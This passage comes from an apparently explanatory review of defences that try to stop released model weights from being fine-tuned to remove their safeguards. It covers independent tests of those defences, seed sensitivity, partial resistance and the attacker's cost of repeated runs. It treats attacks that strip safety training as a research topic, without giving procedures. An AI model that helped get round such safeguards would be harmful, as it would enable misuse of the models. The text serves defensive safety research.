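Li and colleagues conclude that existing immunisation cannot reliably protect released models, and TamperBench results suggest the same for language models. Casper and colleagues compare designers' claims with independent tests. Designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best independently confirmed result is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because 300 steps of 16 examples each make 4,800 examples. But the results of these same methods changed with the seed or the template, so there is reason to discount any figure that only the designers have measured. On this view, a defence that fails under a modest search is worse than none, because a developer may rely on it and release a model they would otherwise have held back.

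Others see partial resistance as useful progress. CLAMP kept more than half of its protection in some of Li and colleagues' tests. CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, which affects many more users than deliberate attacks do. Tuned Booster nearly stopped a small attack hidden in benign data, similar to one that a customer of a fine-tuning service could attempt. Hossain and colleagues present their results partly as a way to find better defences. In five of the six cases they tested, tuning also reduced the loss of ability that the defence caused.

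Both views fit the evidence, because they concern different decisions. Resistance to accidents and small attacks is worth having if the model loses little ability, and a provider that can monitor its customers may need no more than that. But such resistance doesn't justify publishing the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. If a fine-tuning run costs $20 and a defence forces an attacker to try 40 runs, the price of the attack rises from $20 to $800. That would put off a curious teenager but not a group planning a serious attack.
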